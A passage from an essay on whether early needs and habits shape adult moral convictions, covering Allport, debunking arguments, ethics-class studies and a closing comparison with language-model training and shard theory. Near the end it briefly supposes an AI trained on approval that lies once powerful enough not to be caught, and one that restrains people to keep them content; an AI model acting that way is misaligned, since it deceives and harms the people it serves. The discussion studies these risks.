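She first picks the category with the higher average rating, then the best dish in it. If she asks "meat or dairy?", dairy wins by 6.5 to 6 and she has the mild dairy dish, which she rates 7. If, with the same tastes, she asks "spicy or mild?", spicy wins by 7.5 to 5 and she has the spicy meat dish, which she rates 9.

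Aronowitz calls this way of dividing up the options a state space, a term from the study of how people and machines learn from reward. For a robot that only has to escape from a maze, an engineer can work out the most useful state space from the goal, so the state space adds nothing to what the robot is after. People's state spaces come partly from sources other than their goals. In one study that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching a film were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when somebody changed direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb at that point. Old values could shape a person's state space in the same way, and rebuilding all of it after every change of mind would take a lot of effort.

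Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values what she has disavowed, and that she could become consistent by changing either her categories or her stated values. The first claim may go too far. An Englishman may still measure his height in feet after decades of official metres, but that doesn't mean he cares about the unit. If someone suggests "spicy or mild?" to Masha and she happily switches, little seems to remain of the old value except a habit of sorting. If she feels uneasy about switching, Aronowitz's description is more convincing.

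The example is invented, and Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether past values survive in this way. A fairly simple one could test memory, since people remember things less easily across the boundary between two events than within one event. If formerly observant Jews still treat Friday's sunset as a boundary, a reminder of Friday afternoon should help them recall Friday evening less than it helps people who never kept the Sabbath.

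### When a means becomes an end

In the cases so far, earlier learning survives beneath later learning. John Stuart Mill described nearly the reverse in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where a motive outgrows its origin. He argued that people first want money only for what it buys, but come to associate it so strongly with pleasure that they want money itself, often more than they want to spend it. Mill thought virtue could begin the same way. A child behaves well at first to win praise or avoid punishment, and later comes to care about being good.

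Mill thought that a person who came to want money or virtue for its own sake still wanted happiness. Money or virtue had become part of what happiness meant to them, so having it pleased them and lacking it hurt. But he also thought that a person of settled character may go on acting from will alone after the pleasure has faded, because habit has replaced desire in controlling the will.

John Stuart Mill's own life supplied an example. His father had trained him from early childhood to take pleasure in the good of humanity. In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalls asking himself at 20 whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, and realising that he would not. He blamed years of analysis for wearing away feelings that rested on association. But he kept working through that winter by habit, and he argued for reform for the rest of his life. If he remembered it accurately,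 his commitment to reform outlasted the feeling that his training had attached to it.

Gordon Allport's 1937 theory of functional autonomy was more radical. It held that an adult motive can become as independent of its origin as a full-grown tree is of its seed. In one of his examples, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living is now a rich banker and still longs for the sea, although hunger no longer gives him a reason to go. In another, a craftsman still cannot bring himself to do shoddy work, although careful work no longer pays. A student may take a course because it is compulsory, or meets at a convenient hour, and become absorbed in the subject for life.

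If Marta's concern for promises is like the banker's longing for the sea, the origin-only reading of her life is correct. But Allport's critics asked how anyone could tell whether a motive had outgrown its origin. The banker may miss the company, the danger, or being young. The miser, another of Allport's examples, may still be afraid of poverty. Peter Bertocci objected in 1940 that Allport had not explained where an independent motive gets its force if no deeper need supplies it. In 1942 David McClelland, who later developed the theory of implicit motives, suggested that a motive might look independent merely because it was extinguishing slowly. On that view, the banker's longing for the sea would eventually fade.

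By 1961 Allport had conceded that several things were not autonomous, including bodily drives, habits that still depend on reward, childhood fixations and some neuroses. These exceptions leave room for some adult convictions to rest on early needs. They also make the theory harder to test, because its defenders can treat any hidden need a critic finds as another exception.

### Checking for the hidden reward

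Researchers who work with rats can check whether a hidden reward is maintaining a behavior. They train a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they make the rat ill after it eats the pellets, so that it no longer wants them. They then let it press the lever again, without delivering any food. A rat that was working for the pellets now presses less. If it presses as much as before, even though it would refuse a pellet, the pressing has become a habit.

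Bouton's experiments show that practice alone is not enough to produce this independence. With one training method, rats formed a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. With another, in which they could earn food only while a tone sounded, they were still working for the pellets after more than a thousand. What made the difference was how predictable the food was. When every tone brought at least one pellet, pressing became a habit, but when only half the tones did, it remained a way of getting food. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain. (By this reasoning Marta, whose mother was unpredictable, should have gone on seeking comfort for a purpose and not from habit, but pellets are a poor model of mothers.)

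The habits also proved easy to undo. An unexpected kind of food, or a move to a different box, made the rats' pressing depend again on whether they wanted the pellets. The original goal had remained, though the habit hid it. So a motive can look independent of its origin in familiar surroundings and turn out to depend on it elsewhere. Allport's critics could not have known this in 1940, but it strengthens their case. It is uncertain whether this holds for people, because some experimenters have produced such habits in people through long practice, while others have tried several times and failed.

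Allport also had in mind something slightly different from a habit. The rat presses when the lever is in front of it, whereas the banker makes plans to get to the coast while a hundred miles inland. We would expect someone who holds a conviction as an end to find new ways to act on it when the old ones are closed, even where nothing prompts them.

### Removing the motive and changing the setting

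The rat experiments suggest how to separate these possibilities in people. Researchers would compare how firmly three groups hold the same conviction: people whose early need has since been met, people whose surroundings have changed, and people to whom both have happened.

| What keeps the conviction going | Need met, old setting | Need met, new setting | Need unmet, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
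| The old need (support) | Weakens | Weakens | Holds |
| Habit | Holds | Weakens | Holds |
| New learning that covers an old response | Holds | Holds | Gives way to the old response |
| Nothing but the conviction itself (functional autonomy) | Holds | Holds | Holds |

If Marta became less sure about promises after a dependable marriage, while still working with the same colleagues in the same department, the need was supporting her view. If she changed her mind only after she also moved to a country where nobody she met shared her view, habit would be the better explanation. If she moved while she was still insecure and went back to wanting someone to give her orders, her philosophy had hidden an older response without replacing it.

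In real life, these influences rarely change one at a time. People who leave a strict movement tend to lose their friends, their routine and their sense of safety in the same month, and a new marriage often brings a move to a new town. Watching what people do, such as whether they honor a promise that has become hard to keep, would also be better than asking them what they think.

Functional autonomy is the hardest of the four to establish because it predicts no change in any column. To check that the measure can detect a change, the researchers should also give everyone a strong argument against the conviction.

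## Whether an early cause discredits a philosophical conviction

Suppose researchers established that Marta's childhood need for someone dependable still supports her view of promises. Her critics might say that this discredits the view, because it comes from her childhood and not from the arguments she gives. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining how someone came to hold it. It can remove one reason for confidence in the belief, but it cannot show that the belief is false. It is also weaker against one person's unusual views than against values that nearly everyone shares.

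### Nietzsche and James on temperament

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche called every great philosophy so far its author's confession, "a species of involuntary and unconscious auto-biography". He thought philosophers start with a prejudice or a secret wish and look for arguments afterwards, while pretending to have reached their opinions by cool logic. Spinoza wrote out his ethics like a geometry textbook, which Nietzsche saw as the armour of a timid and sickly recluse. He made a partial exception for ordinary scholars, whose curiosity may operate independently of their main interests, such as their families or making money.

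William James made a similar charge twenty years later in *Pragmatism* (1907). He argued that philosophers' temperaments bias them more than any of their more objective premises, yet they never mention temperament because nobody accepts it as a reason. James distinguished "tender-minded" thinkers, who go by principles and tend to be optimistic, religious and convinced of free will, from "tough-minded" thinkers, who go by facts and tend to be pessimistic, irreligious and sceptical. He applied this only to people with strongly marked temperaments, such as Plato and Hegel. He thought most people have mixed temperaments and may end up copying the most impressive philosopher nearby.

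Neither Nietzsche nor James thought that exposing a philosophy's personal source was enough to refute it. Nietzsche even denied that the falseness of an opinion was an objection to it, and asked instead how far the opinion helped people to live. James, according to *The Role of Temperaments in Philosophical Inquiry*, thought that any philosophy worth the name expresses its author's character. He did object to philosophers hiding their temperaments.

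### Whether philosophers' traits predict their views

Yaden and Anderson, in *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), tested James's idea on 314 professional philosophers, most of them professors. The philosophers gave their views on 30 questions, such as whether God exists and whether people have free will, and filled in short questionnaires about themselves. Their answers covered 70 positions, so Yaden and Anderson corrected their exploratory results for 70 comparisons to guard against chance findings. The first five correlations in the table passed that correction. The last three tested predictions that the researchers had registered in advance, and none was significant even without the correction.

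| Trait or experience | Philosophical view | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Religious experience | God exists | .63 |
| Right-leaning politics | God exists | .32 |
| Interest in numbers | Only the results of an act make it right or wrong | .22 |
| Depression and anxiety | Nobody has free will | .21 |
| Use of psychedelics | Some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks | −.21 |
| Agreeableness | A group of non-naturalist views, such as belief in God and a non-physical mind | .07 |
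| Conscientiousness | The same group | .06 |
| Happiness | The same group | −.01 |

None of the five standard personality traits predicted any view strongly enough to pass the correction, and neither did age, gender, income or loneliness. The view closest to Marta's is deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. None of the correlations that passed involved deontology.

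The strict correction could have hidden small effects. With 314 people, a correlation had to reach about .19 to count as significant, and a true correlation of .10 would reach that only about one time in twenty. But James claimed that temperament outweighs everything else, and an effect that large should have been easy to detect. The 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from about −.04 to .18, so agreeableness probably explains at most about 3% of the differences in non-naturalist views. Yaden and Anderson conclude that James "went too far". Their personality test had only two questions per trait, though, which would make any real link look weaker.

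The largest correlation in the table is partly circular, since people who describe an experience as religious are usually religious already. For other correlations, the causation could run in either direction. Depression might make someone doubt free will, or doubting free will might make someone depressed. James reportedly overcame a long depression by deciding to believe in free will. Some philosophers may also have reported the views they defend at work rather than the ones they privately hold.

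Other surveys have also had mixed results. Nick Byrd's *Great minds do not think alike* found that less reflective philosophers were more likely to believe in God, even after controlling for factors such as education. *How do philosophers and nonphilosophers think about philosophy?* (Andow 2022) found no important link between personality and attitudes to intuitions, the immediate judgements that philosophers often use as evidence. Yaden and Anderson did not ask about early fears or attachment to parents, so even their positive results concern adult traits and experiences.

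### The debunking argument

A debunker who wanted to discredit Marta's view would need four premises:

1. An early motive explains why she holds the view.
2. That motive would have produced the view whether or not it was true.
3. A belief produced in this way needs independent support.
4. She has none.

If all four are true, Marta is not justified in believing that a promise is binding no matter how hard it is to keep, but she might still be right. Inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene is a ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and the idea was correct even though daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry.

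#### Does the motive explain the view?

The first premise is the hardest to establish for any individual. Early care predicts little about an adult's relationships and probably even less about their convictions. Marta's view may also have become functionally autonomous, meaning it no longer depends on the motive that first produced it. In that case, her childhood explains how she got the view but not why she keeps it. The debunker can reply that a belief with a bad origin stays doubtful until someone checks it, even if it became independent of that origin long ago.

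The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene supports a version of the first premise that does not depend on childhood. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, he argues that deontology is largely an attempt to justify emotional reactions after the fact, which extends Haidt's account of moral reasoning to a whole school of philosophy. He gives the example of a friend called Alice, who says she chooses men for their wit, charm and kindness, but who after scores of dates has liked every man over six foot four and nobody shorter. We can tell that Alice is rationalising without examining her reasons if we find something else that predicts her choices and has no plausible connection with those reasons.

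Greene thinks emotion predicts deontological judgements in the same way. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say it is acceptable to turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge. Greene thinks this is because pushing someone sets off an emotional alarm, which evolved to restrain violence at close quarters, and pulling a switch does not. Another proposed explanation is that pushing uses the stranger as a means, but most people also accept turning the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the five, where one person's body will stop it, and that uses a person as a means too.

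This would be awkward for a philosopher who claims to derive the difference between the cases from pure reason, but less so for one who openly starts from the judgement that pushing is wrong and builds a theory to fit it, as a scientist fits a theory to observations. Unlike Alice, the second philosopher knows what the theory depends on, though the judgement may still be unreliable.

Greene's account also explains little about why Marta became a deontologist and the colleague in the next office did not, since both presumably recoil from pushing the stranger. If Marta followed her theory even when her feelings pulled the other way, that would be one sign that argument matters to her. Immanuel Kant did this when he held that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for your friend, and Greene accepts the case as an exception to his own account. The test is harder to interpret for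 Marta, because someone who badly needed dependable people might also cling to a rule whatever the consequences.

#### Would it have produced the view anyway?

Greene defends the second premise by arguing that our alarm at close violence reflects the morally irrelevant fact that our ancestors could push each other but had no switches to pull. The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the neuroscience adds nothing of substance to this argument. He argued that we have to rely on a moral intuition to know that the difference between pushing someone and pulling a switch is irrelevant, and Greene tells us to distrust that kind of intuition. In notes replying to Berker, Greene calls Berker's account of the scientific evidence "extremely misleading" but says the criticism helped him sharpen his argument.

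The most influential defence of the second premise is a dilemma for moral realists, who think some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For example, parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who attacked them. She then asks how this influence relates to the independent truths realists believe in.

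If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. We would arrive only by luck, and most of our values are probably wrong. If there is a relation, the realist has to say that evolution favoured people who could perceive moral truths. Street replies that biologists can explain our values more simply. Caring for children helped parents pass on their genes whether or not it was good in the realist's sense, so moral truth adds nothing to the explanation.

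In *Darwin and moral realism*, Knut Skarsaune (2011) defends realism by considering a single moral claim. Skarsaune argues that one side of the dilemma is harmless if the claim is true and the other is harmless if it is false, so evolution adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced.

Street thinks the dilemma applies to other causes besides evolution if two conditions hold. First, the cause must have influenced our values so widely that most of them would be suspect if it distorted them. Second, there must be a better scientific explanation of its influence than that it helped us perceive the truth. Differences between childhoods probably fail the first condition, because they seem to have little effect on convictions. A need that every infant has could have a large effect without making people differ, but then it could not explain why Marta disagrees with her colleagues.

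An early experience may also fail the second condition, because it can teach a person something true. A child whose mother keeps breaking promises learns how this affects someone who relies on them, while a child from a dependable home may never find out. This supports Marta's belief that promises matter a great deal, but gives much less support to her belief that they are binding whatever the consequences of keeping them.

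#### Does she have independent support?

The third premise is reasonable. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading tells us nothing about the room, even if the room happens to be at 20 degrees. The same holds for a belief that a person would have had anyway. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(T\mid E,B)}{P(\neg T\mid E,B)}=\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(\neg T\mid E)}\times\frac{P(B\mid T,E)}{P(B\mid \neg T,E)}$$

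where $T$ means that the view is true, $E$ is the evidence and arguments, and $B$ is the fact that Marta believes it. If her need would have produced the belief either way, the last fraction is 1. So if the arguments alone make her view three times as likely to be true as false, the odds stay at three to one after we learn about her childhood. They also stay at three to one if she was born convinced. This fits a point that Yaden and Anderson take from White, that finding the cause of a belief need not affect whether we should hold it.

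The debunker's case then depends on the fourth premise, and Marta has published arguments. The debunker will say that her need also made those arguments look good. Street raises this worry more generally. We can assess a value only by relying on other values, so if evolution has contaminated all of them, reflection can only check contaminated values against each other.

Marta can check her arguments for the influence of her childhood by showing them to people who had dependable parents, and to people who would like promises to be less strict. If they find the arguments convincing, her childhood cannot be the reason they do. The check isn't perfect, because people who choose to work on promising may share her needs, and colleagues influence each other, but it can give her view independent support. Humanity as a whole cannot check for the influence of evolution in this way, because everyone's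 ancestors evolved.

### Whether the debunker's own views survive

Anyone who debunks a conviction by pointing to its cause has convictions with causes too. Nietzsche thought that every drive tries to philosophise, and his suspicion of other philosophers presumably came from one of his own drives. Greene uses debunking against deontology and in favour of consequentialism, the view that only results matter. But consequentialists rely on judgements too, such as the judgement that suffering is bad, and evolution explains these at least as easily, since creatures that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants. Greene agrees that consequentialist judgement probably has an emotional component, but replies that its emotions work like weights on a scale, whereas deontological ones work like alarms. That may make consequentialists more flexible, but it doesn't show that they are weighing the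 right things.

The objection may also apply to beliefs about what we ought to believe. Berker's class handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common response to Street. If evolution shows that our reasons for action depend on our attitudes, it should show the same about our reasons for belief, and many philosophers find that conclusion absurd. Street thinks the argument probably does apply to reasons for belief.

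Debunkers can exempt ordinary perception from their argument. When someone sees a tiger, it is usually because there is one, and evolution favoured good eyesight for that reason. But the argument's third premise is a claim about what we ought to believe, and nobody learns that by looking. If debunkers defend the premise by saying that it holds up well against everything else we believe, they have to let Marta defend her view of promises in the same way.

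### A Humean reply

Followers of David Hume would question whether Marta's early need distorts her view at all. They hold that a person's reasons for action depend on what that person cares about, so caring about something from infancy may be part of what makes it a reason. Street ends up with a similar view, in which each of us starts with many attitudes, whatever caused them, and a value judgement is true for us if it would survive careful comparison with the rest. On this view, breaking a bone is bad because we mind it and would still mind it after reflection, and the evolutionary explanation of why we mind does not discredit that judgement.

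Marta could say the same about dependability. Children and most adults need people who do what they say they will, and promises matter because of that need. If she didn't have that need, she would lack a reason that most of us have.

This account still allows for mistakes. In Street's example, a man thinks that someone's belonging to another group is a reason to treat them worse. He is wrong if that judgement would not survive reflection on his other values. But it might survive if his prejudices all fit together, and then he would be making no mistake by this test. That is a serious drawback of using this account to save Marta's view.

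The reply also doesn't fully support her view. She argues that promises bind everyone, including people who never much minded being let down, but her own need cannot give them a reason to keep their promises. A need for dependable people would justify a rule with sensible exceptions just as well, since few of us feel betrayed when a friend misses dinner to take a child to hospital.

### Whether argument changes conduct

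If Nietzsche was right that philosophers find arguments for convictions they already hold, arguments should rarely change what anyone does. The little evidence available a decade ago seemed to support this. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of student donations to charity and found no overall effect of ethics teaching, though four studies were too few to settle the question.

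It therefore matters that a class on the ethics of eating meat changed some Californian students' lunches. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) obtained 13,642 receipts from 495 of the students. They chose meat partly because students' opinions about it vary and are probably unstable, which makes them easier to change than most moral convictions. The main result, a relative fall of 13%, counts only purchases of $4.99 or more (UC Riverside, 2020). *Yep, It Replicates!* (Schwitzgebel, 2021) reports that, on another measure, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 28% to 25% (p = .004), a relative fall of 11%. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound during the two months of data.

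The researchers disagree about why it worked. Eric Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence mattered most, since some teaching assistants and classmates may have mentioned that they were vegetarians. He ranked the emotional effect of the video second and rational argument last, while his co-authors thought reason might have had a larger effect. The psychologist Nina Strohminger doubted that one day in class could change students this way and suggested that another small nudge might reverse the change.

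If the students' new conviction came mostly from a teaching assistant's example, it is open to the same debunking argument as Marta's, because the example could have persuaded them just as much if the arguments had been bad. None of the four premises depends on how old the cause is, so it doesn't matter that theirs was a few days old and hers may be decades old.

A second trial tested the effect of the video separately from the rest of the lesson. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and showed half of them a film with footage from factory farms. The students again bought less meat, and the film made no detectable difference. This is evidence against the idea that shocking pictures alone caused the change, although the purchase data were too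 limited to rule out a modest effect from the film. All the students discussed the argument, so social influence remains a possible explanation.

A lecture also reduced meat purchases in a similar trial by Jalil and colleagues. According to The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, some classes heard the 50-minute lecture, which covered climate change and the health benefits of eating less meat, and the researchers analysed 49,301 meal purchases. The result is weaker evidence that moral argument changes behaviour, because the lecture also appealed to the students' own health.

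The evidence on professional ethicists is less encouraging. In several studies, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists behaved no better than professors in other areas of philosophy. In a survey they published in 2014, ethicists were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating meat is wrong, but about as likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The students were young and their opinions were unsettled, and the researchers measured them before and after a class. The professors had decades-old eating habits, and the researchers compared them with other people rather than with their younger selves. That comparison cannot show how ethicists would have behaved if they had not studied ethics. Perhaps some people take up the subject because they find it unusually hard to behave well, and would otherwise have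 behaved worse than their colleagues.

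## How far human value formation resembles the training of AI

Engineers can change an early stage in the training of a language model, an AI system that produces text, and run the later stages again to see the effect. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on Marta, which would mean raising her again with a dependable mother to see whether she still writes about promises. Some AI researchers also hope to learn how machines might come to have values by studying how people do. People and models seem to share some ways of learning, but doctrines and rewards come in nearly the opposite order for a model and a child, and nothing in a model clearly corresponds to fear or hunger.

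### How developers build a language model

Developers start with a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. The numbers begin mostly random. In *pretraining*, the network processes a vast body of text, from scripture and party manifestos to recipes, and predicts each next word (strictly, each piece of a word) from the text before it. The penalty for a prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to lower the penalty, and the network learns grammar, facts and the ways people argue. It can then continue a sermon or an atheist pamphlet, and the penalty depends only on how well it predicts the text, whichever creed the text supports.

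*Post-training* turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers can train it by example, giving it good answers to imitate. They can also train it by reward. The model writes several answers, people or another model score them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Developers can also write principles for how the model should behave and have a model use them to criticise, rewrite or score answers. They train most assistants with some mixture of these methods.

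When developers train by reward, they often add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be

$$P_{\text{after}}(y) \propto P_{\text{before}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $y$ is a possible answer, $r(y)$ is its reward, and a larger $\beta$ ties the model more tightly to its earlier self. Suppose the earlier model flatters the user 90% of the time and is frank 10% of the time, and frankness earns a reward higher by $3\beta$. The frank answer rises to about 69%. Flattery doesn't vanish, because the old probabilities are still in the formula. Real training only approximates this, and some developers leave the penalty out.

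### Shard theory and the juice pouch

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, describes it as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain, each with a rough counterpart in language models: the fine wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, the brain constantly predicts what it will experience next, and a crude inborn system reinforces whatever thoughts have led to reward.

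Their main example is a baby who learns to like juice:

1. The baby's genes build a circuit that produces reward when the baby tastes sugar while hungry. The circuit responds to sugar, and has no information about pouches.
2. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip. The reward strengthens the brain activity that led to the sip, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for a pouch it can see. So far this is only a reflex.
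3. Meanwhile, by constantly predicting, the baby has been learning how the room is laid out. One day it turns towards juice that it remembers is behind it, sees the pouch and grabs it. The reward now strengthens turning round as well, in situations where the baby believes there is juice behind it.
4. After many such episodes the baby has a cluster of habits and small plans that lead to juice. Pope and Turner call this cluster a *shard*. Other shards form around other things, such as friendly adults, and they compete to control what the baby does next.

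Stephan Guyenet describes a similar contest in the lamprey, a primitive fish. Brain regions for fleeing, mating and so on send competing signals, and the region with the strongest signal controls the muscles.

The baby was thinking about juice when it turned round, not about its reward circuit, so the reward strengthens its thoughts about juice, and it comes to want juice rather than reward itself. An adult who likes juice would therefore refuse a wire in the brain that stimulated the sugar circuit, because they would then drink less juice. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) applies the same reasoning to friendship. A friend's smile is rewarding, and it strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to tell a joke. If this is right, we cannot infer what a trained model will pursue from what developers rewarded.

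A shard starts from a visceral motive and ends up aimed at something else, which resembles Allport's functional autonomy. However, Pope and Turner use "value" for any influence on decisions in some context, including a weakness for doughnuts, whereas Schwartz's values hold across situations and people can state them. Pope and Turner also acknowledge that they left out moral philosophy, imitation and the absorption of culture. Their theory may explain how hunger leads to a taste for juice, but it explains much less about how fear might lead someone to adopt an ideology.

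The theory is also hard to test. Pope and Turner point out that it excludes some claims, such as that tall sunflowers make people timid, because most people would never have been rewarded for timidity near sunflowers. But if sunflowers did make people timid, a defender of the theory could probably find something in their past to explain it.

### Means, ends and words

An experiment on rats gives better evidence that something an animal first wanted as a means can become an end. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes the experiment, which John Parkinson and colleagues published in 2005. Rats learned that a signal meant sugar water was coming. The researchers then put them off the sugar water by making them ill, as in the experiments on habit. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the signal. The lever had never produced food, so this was not an old habit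 of working for food. The rats seem to have come to value the signal for its own sake, though the experiment does not show that this would last for years.

Another experiment in the same review complicates the test for support. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. When full, they still pressed as often as hungry rats, as long as no food came. They stopped only after eating the food while full. Meeting a need may therefore change nothing until the animal learns that the goal is now worth less. After ten years of happy marriage, Marta could still hold her view of promises as firmly as ever, until someone broke a promise to her and she noticed that she hardly minded.

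Rigoli's earlier formula for choosing an ultimate value, such as conquest for Alexander, resembles the formula for training a model by reward. Both multiply how likely or appealing an option already was by a term for its reward. Just as the sight of the palace can make Alexander prefer luxury to conquest for a while, a few words in a prompt can change how a model behaves. But unlike Alexander, whose rewards are his own feelings, a model is trained on scores that somebody else assigns.

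Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gives language a much larger role. In a 2023 essay, he argues that human values are mainly concepts, such as fairness or loyalty, that people learn by predicting what others will say and do. Approval and other rewards then attach good or bad feelings to these concepts, and the feelings can spread to other concepts. If someone likes one policy and often hears it mentioned with another, the brain comes to represent the two as similar, and the second starts to seem good too, even if no logic connects them.

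Basic drives matter less in Millidge's account than in shard theory. They strongly guide people who are hungry or in danger, but when people are comfortable, they ask what they *should* do and take the answer largely from their culture, because their drives give them little guidance. Comfortable people's values are therefore only loosely tied to their drives. That would help explain why the motives psychologists infer from people's stories barely agree with the motives people claim. It also suggests that the layered picture should fit people whose basic needs are unmet better than people who are comfortable.

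Millidge expects a model trained on human writing to form much the same concepts of human values as people do. He thinks the harder problem is using reward to make the model reliably act on them. He calls the proposal speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

### Objections from genes and from self-control

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory treats people as nearly blank slates. *The heritability of human values* (Miller, 2022) cites a review of twin studies covering almost 18,000 traits, in which genes accounted on average for about half the differences between people. Political, religious and moral values are also partly heritable. For many traits, genetic influence grows between childhood and adulthood. Miller would expect it to shrink if experience built everything on a few universal rewards.

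Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work influenced shard theory, replied with the example of Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. As a sheltered child she isn't authoritarian, because she never hears such ideas. By adulthood she has met many people and heard many ideas, and she has kept the authoritarian ones. Genes would then matter more with age, even though nobody inherits a doctrine, because an inborn motive selects among the ideas a person encounters. One of the two researchers who developed shard theory also replied that he expected genes to explain about half the variation in values, and that the theory concerns how they do so.

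That reply saves the theory but makes heritability a poor test of it. A more informative claim is that genes cannot attach fear directly to the idea of death, because each child has to learn the idea and stores it in a slightly different set of nerve cells. Byrnes doubts that people are born with a specific fear of death. If he is right, the terror of death that Becker considered the basis of culture must develop from simpler fears.

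Miller answered that a correct account of the wiring would still leave out what it evolved to do. This matters for AI because human drives were selected over a very long time, and those that left people unable to live with others tended to disappear. A developer who copies one or two of these drives into a machine can't rely on that selection to have made them suitable for the new setting.

Other critics say that shard theory neglects deliberate control. Someone on a diet may want a colleague's juice but leave it in the fridge. People also take most of their long-term aims from what others say and do, and only some from their own rewards. Pope and Turner can explain part of this with their example of a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle so as not to feel tempted, which they describe as one shard planning ahead to keep another from activating. But the shopper probably got the idea of a healthy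 diet from a doctor or a magazine, and the theory as they first published it does not explain how such advice becomes a value. This is a serious objection when the theory is applied to ideologies, which people mostly learn from others.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a stated principle a chance to overrule a habit, much as a dieter's resolution does. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* suggests that this written reasoning also gives researchers a better, though imperfect, view of how models reason than they had when people first argued about shard theory.

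Turner later wrote that he had burned out before getting past the basics of shard theory, and that at that point he had not confirmed that real AI systems develop several shards for different situations, though he later found some evidence. He also argued, sensibly, that inferring something about AI from people requires a cause that both share, just as an analogue computer can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both. Shard theory proposes that this cause is the gradual adjustment of an initially random network through prediction and reward. That may justify expecting models to form habits tied to particular situations, but not the same habits as people, because their rewards and experiences are so different.

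### Building in social drives

If human kindness depends partly on inborn drives, developers might try to build similar drives into AI. Byrnes has worked on this idea for years. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a part that holds inborn drives, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) compares those drives to the reward function that a programmer writes for a learning machine, and argues that understanding the social ones might help make advanced AI safe.

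In 2026 Byrnes considered what two of them might do in a machine. Sympathy reward, as he calls it, makes it pleasant when others feel good and unpleasant when they suffer. He thinks that on its own it could produce a machine that restrains everyone and keeps them on a heroin drip. Approval reward makes it pleasant to be well thought of, and in people it grows into pride and respect for norms. This is close to Hart and colleagues' account of small children feeling safe when a parent approves. But a machine that only wanted approval might lie once it was powerful enough not to get caught. Byrnes would prefer one that hates being confused and so comes to take pride in honesty.

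Byrnes expects this plan to fail, but favours it because the others he can think of seem worse. He also warns that human drives have always worked in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. His plan is for a future machine that learns much as a brain does, so even if it worked, it would not show that today's language models have such drives.

*Not just for therapy chatbots* makes a broader case for compassion in AI, using a five-part definition: recognising suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, emotional resonance, tolerating uncomfortable feelings, and being motivated to help. Developers can check whether a model identifies suffering and acts to relieve it, but a model can have emotional resonance and uncomfortable feelings only if it feels something.

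### The reversed order

Children feel hunger, pain and comfort for years before anyone explains an ideology to them, whereas a language model processes arguments for and against nearly every ideology before it gets its first reward. The contrast is a little less sharp because babies also learn by prediction, and Pope and Turner think they need a rough picture of the world before they can have values at all. But babies predict things like milk and faces, not ideological arguments, and they learn from prediction and reward together from birth, while a model mostly learns from prediction first and reward afterward.

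So a model's later principles are built largely on other people's words, including their doctrines. The closest human parallel is Marta at 26, leaving a movement whose teaching she had absorbed, rather than Marta as a baby. The parallel is loose, because Marta believed her movement's teaching, while a newly pretrained model can generate arguments for or against a doctrine without being committed to either side.

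A model also has no body to keep alive. A person's hunger comes back every few hours for life, whereas a model's reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the network, and it is usually no longer calculated after training. The model doesn't go through an infancy in which it can feel but not yet use language, either.

The people who score a model's answers approve and disapprove, as parents do, but their role is not much like a caregiver's. A caregiver's approval matters to a baby because the baby depends on a few particular people and losing them would be dangerous. A developer can replace every scorer without changing the training, as long as the new ones give the same scores.

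### What can persist in a model

Some kinds of persistence still make sense for a model, with a disposition learned in pretraining in place of the early motive.

| Kind of persistence | What would count as evidence in a language model |
|---|---|
| Selection | The post-training examples fit two principles equally well, and changing the pretraining text changes which one the model follows |
| Residue | Associations from pretraining still affect answers in ways that the new principles do not call for |
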